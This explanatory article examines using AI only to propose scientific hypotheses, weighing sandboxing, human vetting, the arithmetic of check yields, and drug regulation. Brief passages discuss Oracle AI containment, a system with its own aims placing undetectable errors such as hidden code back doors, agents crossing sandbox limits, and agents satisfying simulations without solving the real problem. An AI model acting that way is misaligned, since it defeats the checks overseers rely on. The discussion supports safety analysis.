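# Using AI only to propose hypotheses: how well sandboxing and human vetting contain its errors

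## What the practice is and why it is meant to limit harm

Some laboratories and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) only to propose ideas, and people decide which ones to investigate, believe or act on. For example, a biologist might ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, which existing drugs might work against a certain cancer. The model returns a list with a reason for each drug. The biologist crosses out any that look hopeless, and a laboratory adds the rest to cancer cells in a dish and measures how many cells survive. If a drug does nothing, the laboratory has lost some materials and a few weeks. If a doctor had prescribed it from the list, the mistake would have affected a patient.

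An AI system is a hypothesis generator when people use its output only as ideas to investigate, not as findings or decisions. The term depends on how the system is used, so a chatbot that lists drugs for a biologist to investigate is a hypothesis generator, but the same chatbot is not when a patient asks it what to take, because its answer then directly informs a decision.

In reading the list, the biologist is vetting the hypotheses. Vetting means that a person judges a hypothesis before anyone tests it, by reading, reasoning and searching the literature. Trying the drug on cells in the dish is a test. Experiments, trials, fresh analyses of data and formal proof checks all count as tests, because their results do not depend on how plausible the hypothesis sounds. When the test is an analysis of data, the analyst often needs a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like by chance,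 to compare with the claimed pattern.

The laboratory is also a sandbox, a research setting that its owners have arranged so that what happens inside does not reach patients, customers or outside computer systems. The sandbox limits what the system can affect, while vetting and testing limit what people come to believe, and either barrier can fail while the other holds. For example, a program with an open network connection can damage a stranger's computers even if nobody believes its output, and a person can carry a false claim out of a sealed laboratory by publishing it in a journal article. Containment means keeping the harm from an error inside the research setting, through the sandbox, checking, or both.

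### The containment argument

Nobody would need containment if the ideas were reliable. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (2025) lists factual inaccuracies, poor interpretability and inherent bias among the problems of language models in this role, and describes the whole application as nascent. The case for using such systems anyway rests on four premises:

1. A proposal does nothing until someone acts on it.
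2. People check a proposal before they act on it.
3. Checking catches most of the wrong proposals.
4. A wrong proposal that a check catches costs little.

If all four hold, a laboratory can live with a generator that is often wrong.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition when the system only produces text on a screen, but it becomes an empirical claim once someone connects the system to instruments, a network or other software. The other premises are always empirical. Premise 2 describes how an organisation behaves, and it is false when a company puts an idea into a product before checking it for problems.

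The argument depends most on premise 3. A check can pass a bad hypothesis (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false rejection). The people who rely on a check mostly want to know its yield, the share of passing hypotheses that are good. Yield depends on both the check and the base rate, the share of proposed hypotheses that are true or that work. If nearly all the proposed hypotheses are wrong, a check that catches most errors may still pass more bad ones than good ones.

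A checker may also make the same mistakes as the generator. A language model and a biologist who learned from the same textbooks can accept the same false statement, and the biologist's colleague may accept it too. Because of these correlated errors, two checks in a row can catch fewer bad hypotheses than would be expected from their separate records.

Premise 3 also groups vetting and testing together, although one may be done much better than the other. Poor vetting does little harm beyond wasting laboratory time if a good test follows. But vetting is the only check on an idea that is never tested, such as one that someone copies from an AI system into a policy memo.

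Whether premise 4 holds depends on which check catches the error. Vetting takes a few hours of reading, while a cell assay takes weeks and uses materials. A clinical trial takes years and exposes volunteers to the drug, so an error that only a trial can catch leaves the sandbox before anyone catches it.

### Invented statements as hypotheses

Some researchers apply the argument even to statements that a model has made up. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for pairs of drugs that might act together against a line of breast cancer cells while sparing a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They define hallucinations as output that does not necessarily follow from the text a model trained on. They write that hallucinations are harmful in many applications, but that in science some may be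 useful as new hypotheses, which laboratory experiments can then test. *Genesis* (2024), on a project to automate research in systems biology, makes the same claim.

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues allow a model to invent hypotheses, but not facts, correlations or references. In practice, the same sentence can contain both a hypothesis and an invented fact. GPT-4 justified its use of the antifungal drug itraconazole by a supposed effect on the membranes of cancer cells. The drug disrupts fungal membranes by blocking the production of ergosterol, a substance that mammalian cells do not make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about this directly, it answered correctly.

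A careful reader might well have rejected the pair because the reason given for it was bad, and would have lost the combination that scored highest in the first screen. The assay's result didn't depend on that reason, but vetting relies largely on reasons. Invented support therefore damages vetting far more than testing, and treating hallucinations as hypotheses is defensible only if they are then tested.

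Abdel-Rehim and colleagues argue that more new hypotheses mean better chances of discovery, and they expect AI to make the intellectual part of research cheaper. They count laboratory work as the other cost, but it may not get cheaper at the same pace. When ideas cost almost nothing to generate, the expense shifts to checking them. The group tested all twelve pairs in GPT-4's first list, so no human selection took place, but few laboratories could test twelve thousand. When there are too many hypotheses to test, people have to choose, and their vetting determines which good ideas get tested.

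### Where the reasoning comes from

The practice relies on a distinction that Hans Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) between the context of discovery, or how a person arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, or how the idea stands up as a claim to knowledge. A standard illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail suggested the ring structure of benzene to him. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene and its derivatives behave, and the dream was not evidence for or against it.

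Abdel-Rehim and colleagues cite Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* for the idea that research starts from a hypothesis that may or may not be true. On this view, a drug pair that a model hallucinates is no worse a starting point than a molecule that a chemist saw in a dream.

The distinction is a reason not to dismiss an idea because of its source, but the source still affects how much checking the idea needs. A modest check that is enough for ideas from a source that is usually right may be nearly worthless for ideas from one that is usually wrong.

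Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the practice its best-known early success in medicine. In 1986 he compared two bodies of research that rarely cited each other. One was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels, mostly in the fingers, close up in the cold. Patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. The other was about dietary fish oil, which makes blood less viscous and platelets less prone to clump. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. This kind of reasoning looks for cases where A changes B and B matters in C, but nobody has yet connected A with C.

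Swanson offered this as a hypothesis, and in 1989 a small double-blind trial by Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues tested it. The trial found that fish oil delayed the onset of attacks in patients with primary Raynaud's, but not in patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease. Swanson later helped develop Arrowsmith, a computer program that searches the literature for links of this kind. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* still cites work on Arrowsmith.

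AI safety researchers arrived at a similar arrangement from a different worry. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They wanted to keep a machine far more capable than people, with goals that might be flawed, from using its power on the world. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

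*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed design called Scientist AI. One component generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions with probabilities. In research, the system would maintain several competing theories and look for the experiment most likely to reduce the uncertainty among them. People would run or simulate that experiment, and the cycle would repeat with the new data. The design is a research plan, and its safety claims are arguments about how such a system would behave rather than measurements of one.

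Bengio and colleagues accept that words can do harm. An election forecast can change the election once people read it, which is an exception to premise 1. They would therefore ask for predictions about a hypothetical world in which the system's answer has no influence. Each query would go to a new instance with no memory of earlier queries, and a second instance could judge whether showing people the answer might cause harm. They concede that asking for plans of action could bring back the dangers of a goal-seeking system, because selecting high-probability plans might mimic pursuing a reward. A list of experiments to run is close to a plan, and they also want a guardrail on it to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments.

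The same paper gives a reason to doubt premise 3. Honest mistakes aren't placed to avoid detection, so checkers find some of them, but a system with its own aims could put errors where checkers can't find them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of computer code with hidden back doors.

Bengio and colleagues' answer for Scientist AI is partly mathematical. The system would weigh theories by Bayesian rules, under which each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory's prior probability 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times lower, and would probably make the theory fit the data worse. Bengio and colleagues add that the threat needs more research. The calculation protects only a system that actually weighs theories this way. Partly for that reason, they would train the full version from scratch, since a model that has learned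 by imitating people may have picked up human-like agency. The language models that laboratories now use to generate hypotheses learned by imitating people.

### The same reasoning in drug and AI rules

Medicines regulators have written a version of the containment argument into their guidance. The trade publication Pink Sheet explained the reasoning when the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published its draft. A poor AI tool in early discovery may produce a molecule that never becomes a drug, or no useful molecule at all, and the company loses resources. In a late-stage trial, where the tool might set a patient's dose, the same weakness can injure someone.

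The final version of the EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) distinguishes "high patient risk" from "high regulatory impact", meaning a substantial influence on a regulator's decision. According to RAPS's *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML*, the agency chose these terms over "high risk" after the European Union's AI Act had given "high-risk" a specific legal meaning. The EMA accepts that using AI to discover drugs can have a low regulatory impact, provided poor performance "only affects the developer", so it does not exempt all uses of AI in discovery.

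The lighter treatment ends when results become part of the evidence a company submits for review. The EMA then expects the company to follow the principles for non-clinical development, which covers laboratory and animal studies. The company should also review its models and datasets for bias, including bias against people with less common genotypes. Requirements tighten as the work gets closer to patients. An AI model that assigns treatments or doses in an early trial can count as high patient risk. In the pivotal trials that support an approval, the company must freeze its models before anyone unblinds the data.

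The drug industry's European federation, EFPIA, goes further than the sentence on discovery. It says the EMA and the national authorities have no remit over AI uses that do not affect a medicine's benefit-risk balance or regulatory decisions.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, does not cover AI in drug discovery. This exemption ends when the nonclinical phase begins, which the guidance treats, in a footnote, as the start of a drug's life cycle. The guidance also excludes internal uses such as scheduling or drafting, provided that they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

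The guidance makes nonbinding recommendations, and in 2026 the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft. The same page mentions more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, so the agency regularly receives some form of AI output.

The two agencies have since aligned more closely, publishing joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. The law firm Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes the principles as voluntary and as covering the generation of evidence from early research onward. European regulators met the industry again on 5 October 2026, in a forum that sets no new binding requirements. According to ICT&health's *Zoektocht naar Europese regels voor AI in geneesmiddelenonderzoek*, the regulatory problem is that an algorithm that performs well in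 a research setting does not automatically produce evidence fit for a regulator's decision.

Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou point out in *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI* that the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies across sectors. Its Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Under Recital 25, any other AI system that researchers use remains subject to the Act. A general-purpose chatbot is therefore not exempt even when used in a laboratory, because its maker did not build it only for science. This places little practical burden on the biologist, since the Act does not class listing drug candidates as a high-risk use. A purpose-built research system loses the exemption if a hospital starts using it to guide treatment. Article 2(8) separately excludes research and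 testing on AI systems before they reach the market, but not tests under real-world conditions.

The EMA's exemption depends on where a result goes, the FDA's on the phase of development, and the AI Act's on the purpose for which someone built the system. The same list of drugs can therefore fall under one exemption but not another. None of these texts sets a standard for how well people must vet ideas during discovery. The regulators rely on later checks and do not observe the stage where premise 3 applies.

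### Three ways of dividing the work

How much of the containment argument applies to a given project depends on what the AI system does besides proposing.

In the simplest arrangement, the system only suggests hypotheses, and people, or machines under their direction, run the experiment and work out the result. The drug-pair study comes close to this. GPT-4 named the pairs, a laboratory screened them, and separate software calculated how strongly the drugs in each pair reinforced each other. But GPT-4 also had a part in the test, because the researchers asked it to choose the controls, the drug pairs with a known or expected effect against which they would judge the new ones. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues judged the choices fair but wrote that it may have been wiser to pick the controls themselves.

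Other systems both propose hypotheses and analyse results. Two of them, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Co-Scientist has proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that showed promise in cell lines, and Robin has proposed treatments for a common cause of blindness. Both use several AI agents with separate tasks to generate hypotheses, propose experiments, interpret the results and refine the hypotheses. According to Nature's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. The Scientist AI design also belongs in this group because it would revise its own theories after each new result.

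This arrangement leaves premise 1 intact, because people still decide what to do, but it makes the test less independent. The cells respond as before, but the system that proposed the idea now also interprets their response, so a misunderstanding behind the proposal can carry over into the reading of the data. A scientist reviewing the work can remove that error only by going back to the measurements, not by reading the system's summary of them.

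Finally, the system may also run the experiments, through laboratory robots or, where the subject is software, by executing code. *Genesis* describes work towards this kind of automation in biology. Premise 1 then no longer holds, since a proposal can become an action without a person deciding to carry it out, and premise 2 holds only if someone has built a check into the loop. A test can still refute a bad idea, but the AI system now runs the test itself, with whatever equipment and network access it needs. The limits of the sandbox then have to prevent the harm that a person's decision was meant to prevent before, and AI agents have already crossed such limits.

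## The arithmetic of checking proposed hypotheses

Three numbers determine the yield of a check: the base rate, *p*; the share of good hypotheses that the check passes, *s*; and the share of bad ones that it passes, *f*, called the false-pass rate.

Suppose a system makes *N* proposals. Then *pN* of them are good and (1 − *p*)*N* are bad. The check passes *psN* good ones and (1 − *p*)*fN* bad ones. Dividing the good ones that pass by everything that passes gives the yield, and *N* cancels out:

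yield = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Doctors use the same formula to calculate the chance that a patient is ill after a positive test. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied it to research, with statistical significance as the check. He estimated that a positive result from a good randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment was thought as likely to work as not before the trial. For a large exploratory study in a field with one true relationship for every ten false ones, his estimate was about 20%.

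### A worked example

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses and 50 of them are good. Reviewers pass 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. They keep 40 good hypotheses and 95 bad ones, a yield of about 30%. Most of what they keep is bad, even though they reject 90% of the bad hypotheses, because the bad ones outnumbered the good ones 19 to 1 at the start.

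The laboratory then tests all 135 survivors. The test has *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, and its errors are independent of those made in vetting. It passes 36 good ideas and about 5 bad ones, which brings the yield to 88%.

The calculation is shorter in odds, the ratio of good to bad hypotheses, because each check multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*. The odds start at 1 to 19. Vetting multiplies them by 8 and the test by 18, which gives about 7.6 good hypotheses for each bad one. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes drug development the same way, with one such factor each for discovery, preclinical work and clinical trials. Lowering *f* can usually raise the yield more than raising *s* can. Halving the false-pass rate of the vetting would double the odds, while passing every good hypothesis instead of 80% would raise them by only a quarter.

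Without vetting, the laboratory would have to run 1,000 tests instead of 135 and would end up with 45 good ideas and about 48 bad ones. Vetting removes most of those bad ideas, but it also discards nine good ones that the test would have confirmed.

Repeating the test helps if a hypothesis has to pass every time. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication raises the chance that a finding is true. In the example, a second independent test with the same error rates would leave about 32 good ideas and, on average, 0.25 bad ones. But if ten laboratories each test the 135 ideas and people believe any idea that passes once, about 38 bad ones get through and the yield drops to 51%.

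The formula follows from the definitions, so disputes about it are over the numbers people put in. Goodman and Greenland (2007), responding to Ioannidis under his own title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect. They objected that his model allowed no study to supply more than modest evidence, which made his argument partly circular. A result that chance would produce once in a million tries is much better evidence than one that chance would produce once in twenty, but a single value of *f* treats them the same. Ioannidis (2007) replied, again under the same title, that his equations work with any threshold.

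*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out another simplification, that every hypothesis counts as either true or false. A drug that shrinks tumours by 2% is hard to place in either group. The same paper reports that Ioannidis's base rates have been criticised as too pessimistic. Few laboratories know the base rate of their own AI system, although the yield depends on it. In the example, a base rate of 20% instead of 5% would have raised the yield after vetting alone to 67%.

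### Vetting that is no better than chance

If the people who vet the list do no better than tossing a coin, *s* and *f* are both 0.5. They pass 25 good ideas and 475 bad ones, so the yield stays at 5% and half of the good ideas are lost. The test that follows leaves about 23 good ideas and 24 bad ones, which is the same yield as testing without vetting but half as many discoveries.

The review *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a drug discovery screen in which a computer program ranked 138 million molecules by how well they should fit a dopamine receptor. Inspecting the candidates by eye led researchers to more potent molecules but did not raise the share that worked.

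Stricter checks usually reject more good ideas. *VERITAS* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this trade-off in its measurements of an AI system that tests hypotheses about medical images. With smaller language models, the system overclaimed in 7.2% of cases and wrongly refuted true hypotheses in 24.2%. With the most capable models, overclaiming rose to 20.0% and false refutation fell to 12.6%. The smaller models wrote weaker code, which often produced null or invalid statistics for hypotheses that the data supported, so their lower overclaiming rate was not a sign of caution.

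If those figures were the false-pass and false-rejection rates for the 1,000 proposals, the yield would be about 36% with the smaller models and about 19% with the larger ones. But the larger models would find more of the good ideas, 44 instead of 38. Which models a laboratory should prefer depends on what happens to the bad ideas afterwards.

Error rates measured on one set of ideas are also hard to apply to another. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) reports a pre-registered experiment on automated research in two domains. Stricter checks removed bad candidates that the researchers had constructed, but they did not measurably improve discoveries when the candidates came from a language model. One reason was that the model's proposals within a session were usually all based on a correct reading of the task or all based on a mistaken one, which left a feasibility check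 little to separate. A demanding stress test helped only where the conditions of use were also demanding, and elsewhere it mostly rejected good ideas.

Similar proposals also make the averages in the example less reliable. If all 1,000 ideas in a batch rest on one assumption, a base rate of 5% may mean that one batch in twenty contains good ideas and the other nineteen contain none.

### When two checks share a blind spot

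The 88% yield depends on the test being independent of the vetting. Suppose that, for half of the 95 bad ideas that survived vetting, the test misses the same flaws the vetting did. Those roughly 48 ideas all pass, as do 5% of the other half, or about two more. With 36 good ideas and about 50 bad ones passing, the yield falls to 42%.

For example, a hospital may have scanned its sickest patients on one machine. An AI system finds that a faint texture in the scans predicts death. A radiologist sees the texture and finds the idea plausible. An analyst then tests it on other patients from the same hospital and finds the same pattern, because the machine produces the texture. Their agreement adds very little evidence because all three relied on scans with the same flaw.

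The test still wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas in general, but the only bad ideas that reach it are those somebody has already mistaken for good ones.

Making the test more precise does not solve this. If it passed every good idea and caught every bad one outside the blind spot, 40 good ideas and about 48 bad ones would remain, a yield of 46%. Ioannidis makes the same point with a bias term *u*, the share of analyses that are reported as positive when they should not be. Larger samples can reduce a study's ordinary error rates, but as those rates approach zero, the yield rises only toward *R*/(*R* + *u*), where *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses.

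In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a second measure can even lower the yield, if that measure agrees closely with the first but only weakly with the outcome that matters. They conclude that people should not call a laboratory model valid just because its results match those of other models. In drug regulation, the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly calls for developers to test their models against patient outcomes and not merely against other models.

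Some independence between proposer and checker is easy to arrange. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses an AI agent to verify hypotheses about how language models behave. The agent receives the hypothesis without the reasoning or logs that led to it, and is told to try to disprove it as well as confirm it. Withholding the reasoning keeps a persuasive but wrong argument from influencing the check, but it doesn't address mistakes that the proposing and verifying agents both learned from the same training data. Only a different kind of evidence can expose those.

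### Putting a price on the errors

Yield alone does not tell a laboratory whether its checks are good enough, because some bad ideas do far more damage than others. The expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = cost of checking + (number of final false passes × harm of each)

If vetting one idea costs 1 unit and testing one costs 100, the checks in the original example cost 1,000 units for vetting and 13,500 for testing. About five false ideas still pass. If each one leads the laboratory into follow-up work worth 1,000 units, that adds about 4,750 units, for a total loss of a little over 19,000. If a company instead builds each one into a product after the same checks, and each does a million units of damage, the loss is close to 5 million.

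The formula also gives a rough rule for when a test is worth running. The test here costs 13,500 units and removes about 90 bad ideas, so it is worth running if a false pass does more than 150 units of harm. If the test shares the blind spot, it removes only about 45, and the threshold rises to 300 units. An organisation that wants to count lost opportunities would add a third term for the good ideas it rejected, 14 in this example.

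### More proposals for the same laboratory

Suppose the AI system now proposes 10,000 hypotheses, but the laboratory can still test only 135. If 5% of the proposals are good, vetting passes 400 good ideas and 950 bad ones. If the laboratory picks 135 of these at random, it tests 40 good ideas and 95 bad ones and makes the same 36 discoveries as before, even though the readers vetted ten times as many proposals. If the readers have no extra time, they can give each proposal only a tenth of the attention, and their error rates probably rise.

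The result is worse if the additional ideas are weaker than the first thousand. Suppose the 10,000 proposals contain 100 good ones, twice as many as before but only 1% of the total. Vetting now passes 80 good ideas and 990 bad ones, so only 7.5% of the ideas that pass are good. Among the 135 that the laboratory tests, about 10 are good. The test confirms nine of them and wrongly passes six bad ones. The laboratory therefore confirms a quarter as many good ideas as before, and the share of confirmed ideas that are good falls from 88% to 59%.

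*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) expresses the imbalance as "verification pressure". This is the rate of new claims times the effort needed to check one, divided by the capacity for checking. When the pressure is above one, people can check only some of the claims. With 1,350 vetted ideas and capacity for 135 tests, it is ten.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the cost of generating a hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of physical tests will hardly fall without major investment. Automating ideas would therefore move the backlog to the laboratory. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that an abundance of hypotheses may hold science back if nobody can verify them reliably at scale. Their co-author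 Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, recommends automatic checks wherever possible and human oversight where a question needs scientific judgement.

The base rate will probably fall as volume grows, because a system asked for 10,000 ideas has to include weaker ones than it would in a list of its ten best, and the easier discoveries run out. Ioannidis drew the same conclusion about fields that test many relationships with little preselection. His example is a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, when only about ten are truly linked. With a 60% chance of detecting each true link and the usual significance threshold of 5%, the study finds about six true links and 5,000 false ones, so about 0.12% of its significant results are true.

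Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, prove a version of this, which they call a contamination trap, for AI systems that generate candidates, verify them and retrain on those that pass. As new discoveries become rarer, a verifier with a fixed false-pass rate comes to accept wrong results faster than right ones. The yield stays at 50% or more only if the false-pass rate *f* is at most *sp*/(1 − *p*). If the verifier passes 80% of good proposals (*s* = 0.8), that limit is 4.2% when one proposal in twenty is good, 0.8% when one in a hundred is, and 0.08% when one in a thousand is.

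In the mathematical model, retraining can make the damage last, because a system that learns from a wrong result that passed the checks may produce similar results more often. Tying each new version to a fixed base model limits this drift but does not remove the wrong results already in the collection. People can also help before checking starts by steering the system towards areas where it would otherwise rarely look and where new discoveries are more likely.

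### Why the top-ranked ideas disappoint

A laboratory with more candidates than it can test would normally rank them and test those with the highest scores. This works better than choosing at random, but the top-ranked ideas nearly always turn out worse than their scores suggest.

Scores and the true quality of the ideas can both be standardized to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is *r* and the relationship is linear, an idea that scores *z* has an expected quality of *rz*. With *r* = 0.3, an idea that scores 2, better than about 98% of the list, has an expected quality of 0.6.

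The shortfall can occur even if the scoring is unbiased. A score reflects an idea's quality plus other things, such as how well the text describes it, and the top-scoring ideas tend to be those that benefit from both. If scores and quality follow normal distributions, about a quarter of the ideas that score 2 are worse than average. About 14% are among the best 5% of all ideas, so the ranking is useful, but most ideas that score 2 have a quality below 2.

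Drug researchers have long dealt with this because computers can score far more molecules than laboratories can test. According to *vScreenML v2.0*, one supplier can make any of about 29 billion compounds on demand, while conventional laboratory screening usually covers no more than about 2 million. Docking programs score molecules by estimating how well each one fits a protein. The review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* notes that larger libraries produce better scores but also more artefacts, which are molecules that score well because of a weakness in the program. When artefacts are concentrated among the highest-scoring molecules, the expected quality of those molecules falls below *rz*.

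So far, larger libraries have still given better results. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites both single screens and side-by-side comparisons in which hit rates and potency improved with library size. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a library of 2.6 billion molecules gave more potent compounds than one of 7 million, and a higher hit rate among the top-scoring molecules. The researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, which weakens the comparison. The results fit the formula, since *rz* rises with *z* as long as the scores have some connection with quality, and it rises more when *r* is larger.

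### Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug development became much less efficient while its tools improved. Chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year after the 1980s and 1990s, and automated screening cut the cost of testing a library tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

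In their model, each candidate has a true value, such as how it would perform in patients, and a measured value from a laboratory model of the disease. They call the correlation between the two the laboratory model's predictive validity. A company takes forward the candidates whose measured value is above a threshold. If it can screen more candidates, it can raise that threshold, for example from the top hundredth to the top thousandth.

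The calculations covered yields when one candidate in 100 is good and when one in 100,000 is. Over much of the range, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the yield more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, even increasing the number of candidates by several factors of ten made almost no difference.

The *rz* formula illustrates why. With a correlation of 0.3, an idea that just makes the top 1% scores 2.32 and has an expected quality of 0.70. A laboratory that can look at ten times as many ideas can raise its cut-off to the top 0.1%, where the score is 3.09 and the expected quality is 0.93. Raising the correlation to 0.4 also gives 0.93, with the cut-off still at the top 1% and no extra ideas.

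In this model, one good check also works better than a series of mediocre ones. If one candidate in ten is good and each check keeps the top tenth, one check with a correlation of 0.9 requires 14 candidates for each good one found. Two checks with correlations of 0.7 require 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 require 70. The single check also has the highest yield. Four checks with correlations of 0.3 require about 739 candidates for each good one found, and about half of the candidates they pass are still bad.

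Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the most predictive disease models become unnecessary because they lead to cures, so research has moved to diseases for which only poor models exist. Predictive validity is difficult to measure because nobody can give thousands of drug candidates to patients to check how well the laboratory ranked them. The main calculations assume normal distributions. Other distributions often gave similar results, but not always.

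A laboratory that adopts an AI hypothesis generator but keeps its old tests mainly gains more candidates, which in this model matter less than better tests. If the generator's proposals are also better on average, they raise the base rate, which is a separate gain.

### What a test costs in different fields

The number of AI-proposed hypotheses a field can use depends on the cost of testing each one. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a 2026 preprint review by Zitnik and four colleagues, contrasts mathematics and program search with biomedicine. In the first two, a computer can check a candidate at negligible cost and often immediately. Programs that generate and score many candidates have improved the known bounds on some problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

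| Test | Cost and delay | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof check | Negligible, often immediate | The formal statement may not be the one that people had in mind |
| Scoring a program | Negligible, often immediate | The score may leave out something that matters |
| Cell assay | Materials and weeks of work | The effect may not occur in patients |
| Clinical trial | Years, large sums and human volunteers | The result may not hold for other kinds of patients |

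A low base rate of correct proposals hardly matters when a proof checker can test them all. Even if only one in a million is correct, the checker lets almost no false proofs through. People don't need to vet the proposals first, so they don't discard good ideas for sounding odd. At the same base rate, testing every hypothesis with a cell assay would take about a million assays for each correct one.

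The cost and time needed to test a hypothesis vary widely within biology. Reis-Filho and Chang place protein design near the cheap end, close to software, but note that other experiments can take years, cost millions of dollars and still give ambiguous results. New medicines are at the far end. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring one to market and say the process can take a decade. Trials also need volunteers, and the supply is limited. If AI produces treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

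Computer simulations can do some of the checking, but Tomašev and colleagues would use them only to filter hypotheses before an experiment. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that satisfy the simulation without solving the real problem. Old data, such as hospital records, can show that two things occur together, but on their own they seldom establish that one causes the other.

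When tests are expensive, choosing what to test becomes a research problem of its own. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes this problem as deciding which experimental information is worth acquiring next and how much to spend on it.

### When containment holds, and what it never covers

Containment depends first on people keeping untested ideas inside the sandbox. In the worked example, an idea that has passed only vetting has a 30% chance of being good, while one that has also passed a test has an 88% chance. When there are more proposals than available tests, the organisation has to keep the untested ones in the sandbox, however promising they look.

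The false-pass rate of the checks also has to stay well below the base rate, even as the base rate falls. This requires a test that uses evidence neither the AI system nor the people vetting its ideas relied on. Otherwise, a false-pass rate that looks low on paper may be ten times higher for the ideas that reach the test, as in the blind-spot example.

Finally, the organisation must be able to bear the harm from the errors that remain. With 95 bad ideas and a false-pass rate of 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. Getting that chance below 1% would require a test that wrongly passes only about one bad idea in 10,000. Few tests outside mathematics are that good, so where a single mistake would be catastrophic, people need some protection besides checking.

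Even when all of this holds, 95 of the 135 tests in the example go to bad ideas. Testing ideas from published human research can also waste a lot of effort. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports on a review of 57 drug projects, more than two-thirds of which ended after running into major discrepancies with the published data. In another analysis, researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies.

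The checks in the example also reject 14 of the 50 good ideas. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody normally tests an idea after rejecting it. A laboratory can estimate them by testing a random sample of its rejects, but this uses scarce tests on ideas its experts consider bad.

The calculation does not cover ideas that are dangerous to know, such as a recipe for a new toxin. Such an idea is harmful because it is correct, so the formula would count it as a success, and a test that confirmed it would make it more dangerous.

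## Experiments on whether experts can spot bad ideas before testing

The worked example assumed that reviewers pass 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. A group at Stanford University tested how well real reviewers judge ideas, using proposals written by people and by a language model. Experts first rated the written proposals. Other researchers then carried out 43 of them, spending about 100 hours on each, and a new panel judged the results.

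### Ratings on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 artificial intelligence researchers $300 each to write one research idea. Most worked in natural-language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The ideas had to concern prompting, which means changing the instructions given to a language model to get better results. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving mathematical answers, and spent 5.5 hours on average.

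For the AI ideas, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. It produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after a program removed near-duplicates. The same model then ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs over five rounds. In an earlier trial on conference submissions, this ranking method picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time.

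The AI ideas that reached the reviewers had therefore already been chosen over many others. Each human writer submitted a single idea, which on average they placed in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the study compared selected AI ideas with fairly ordinary human ones.

Every proposal followed the same template, with a motivation, a method and a step-by-step experiment plan, and a language model rewrote them all in the same style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

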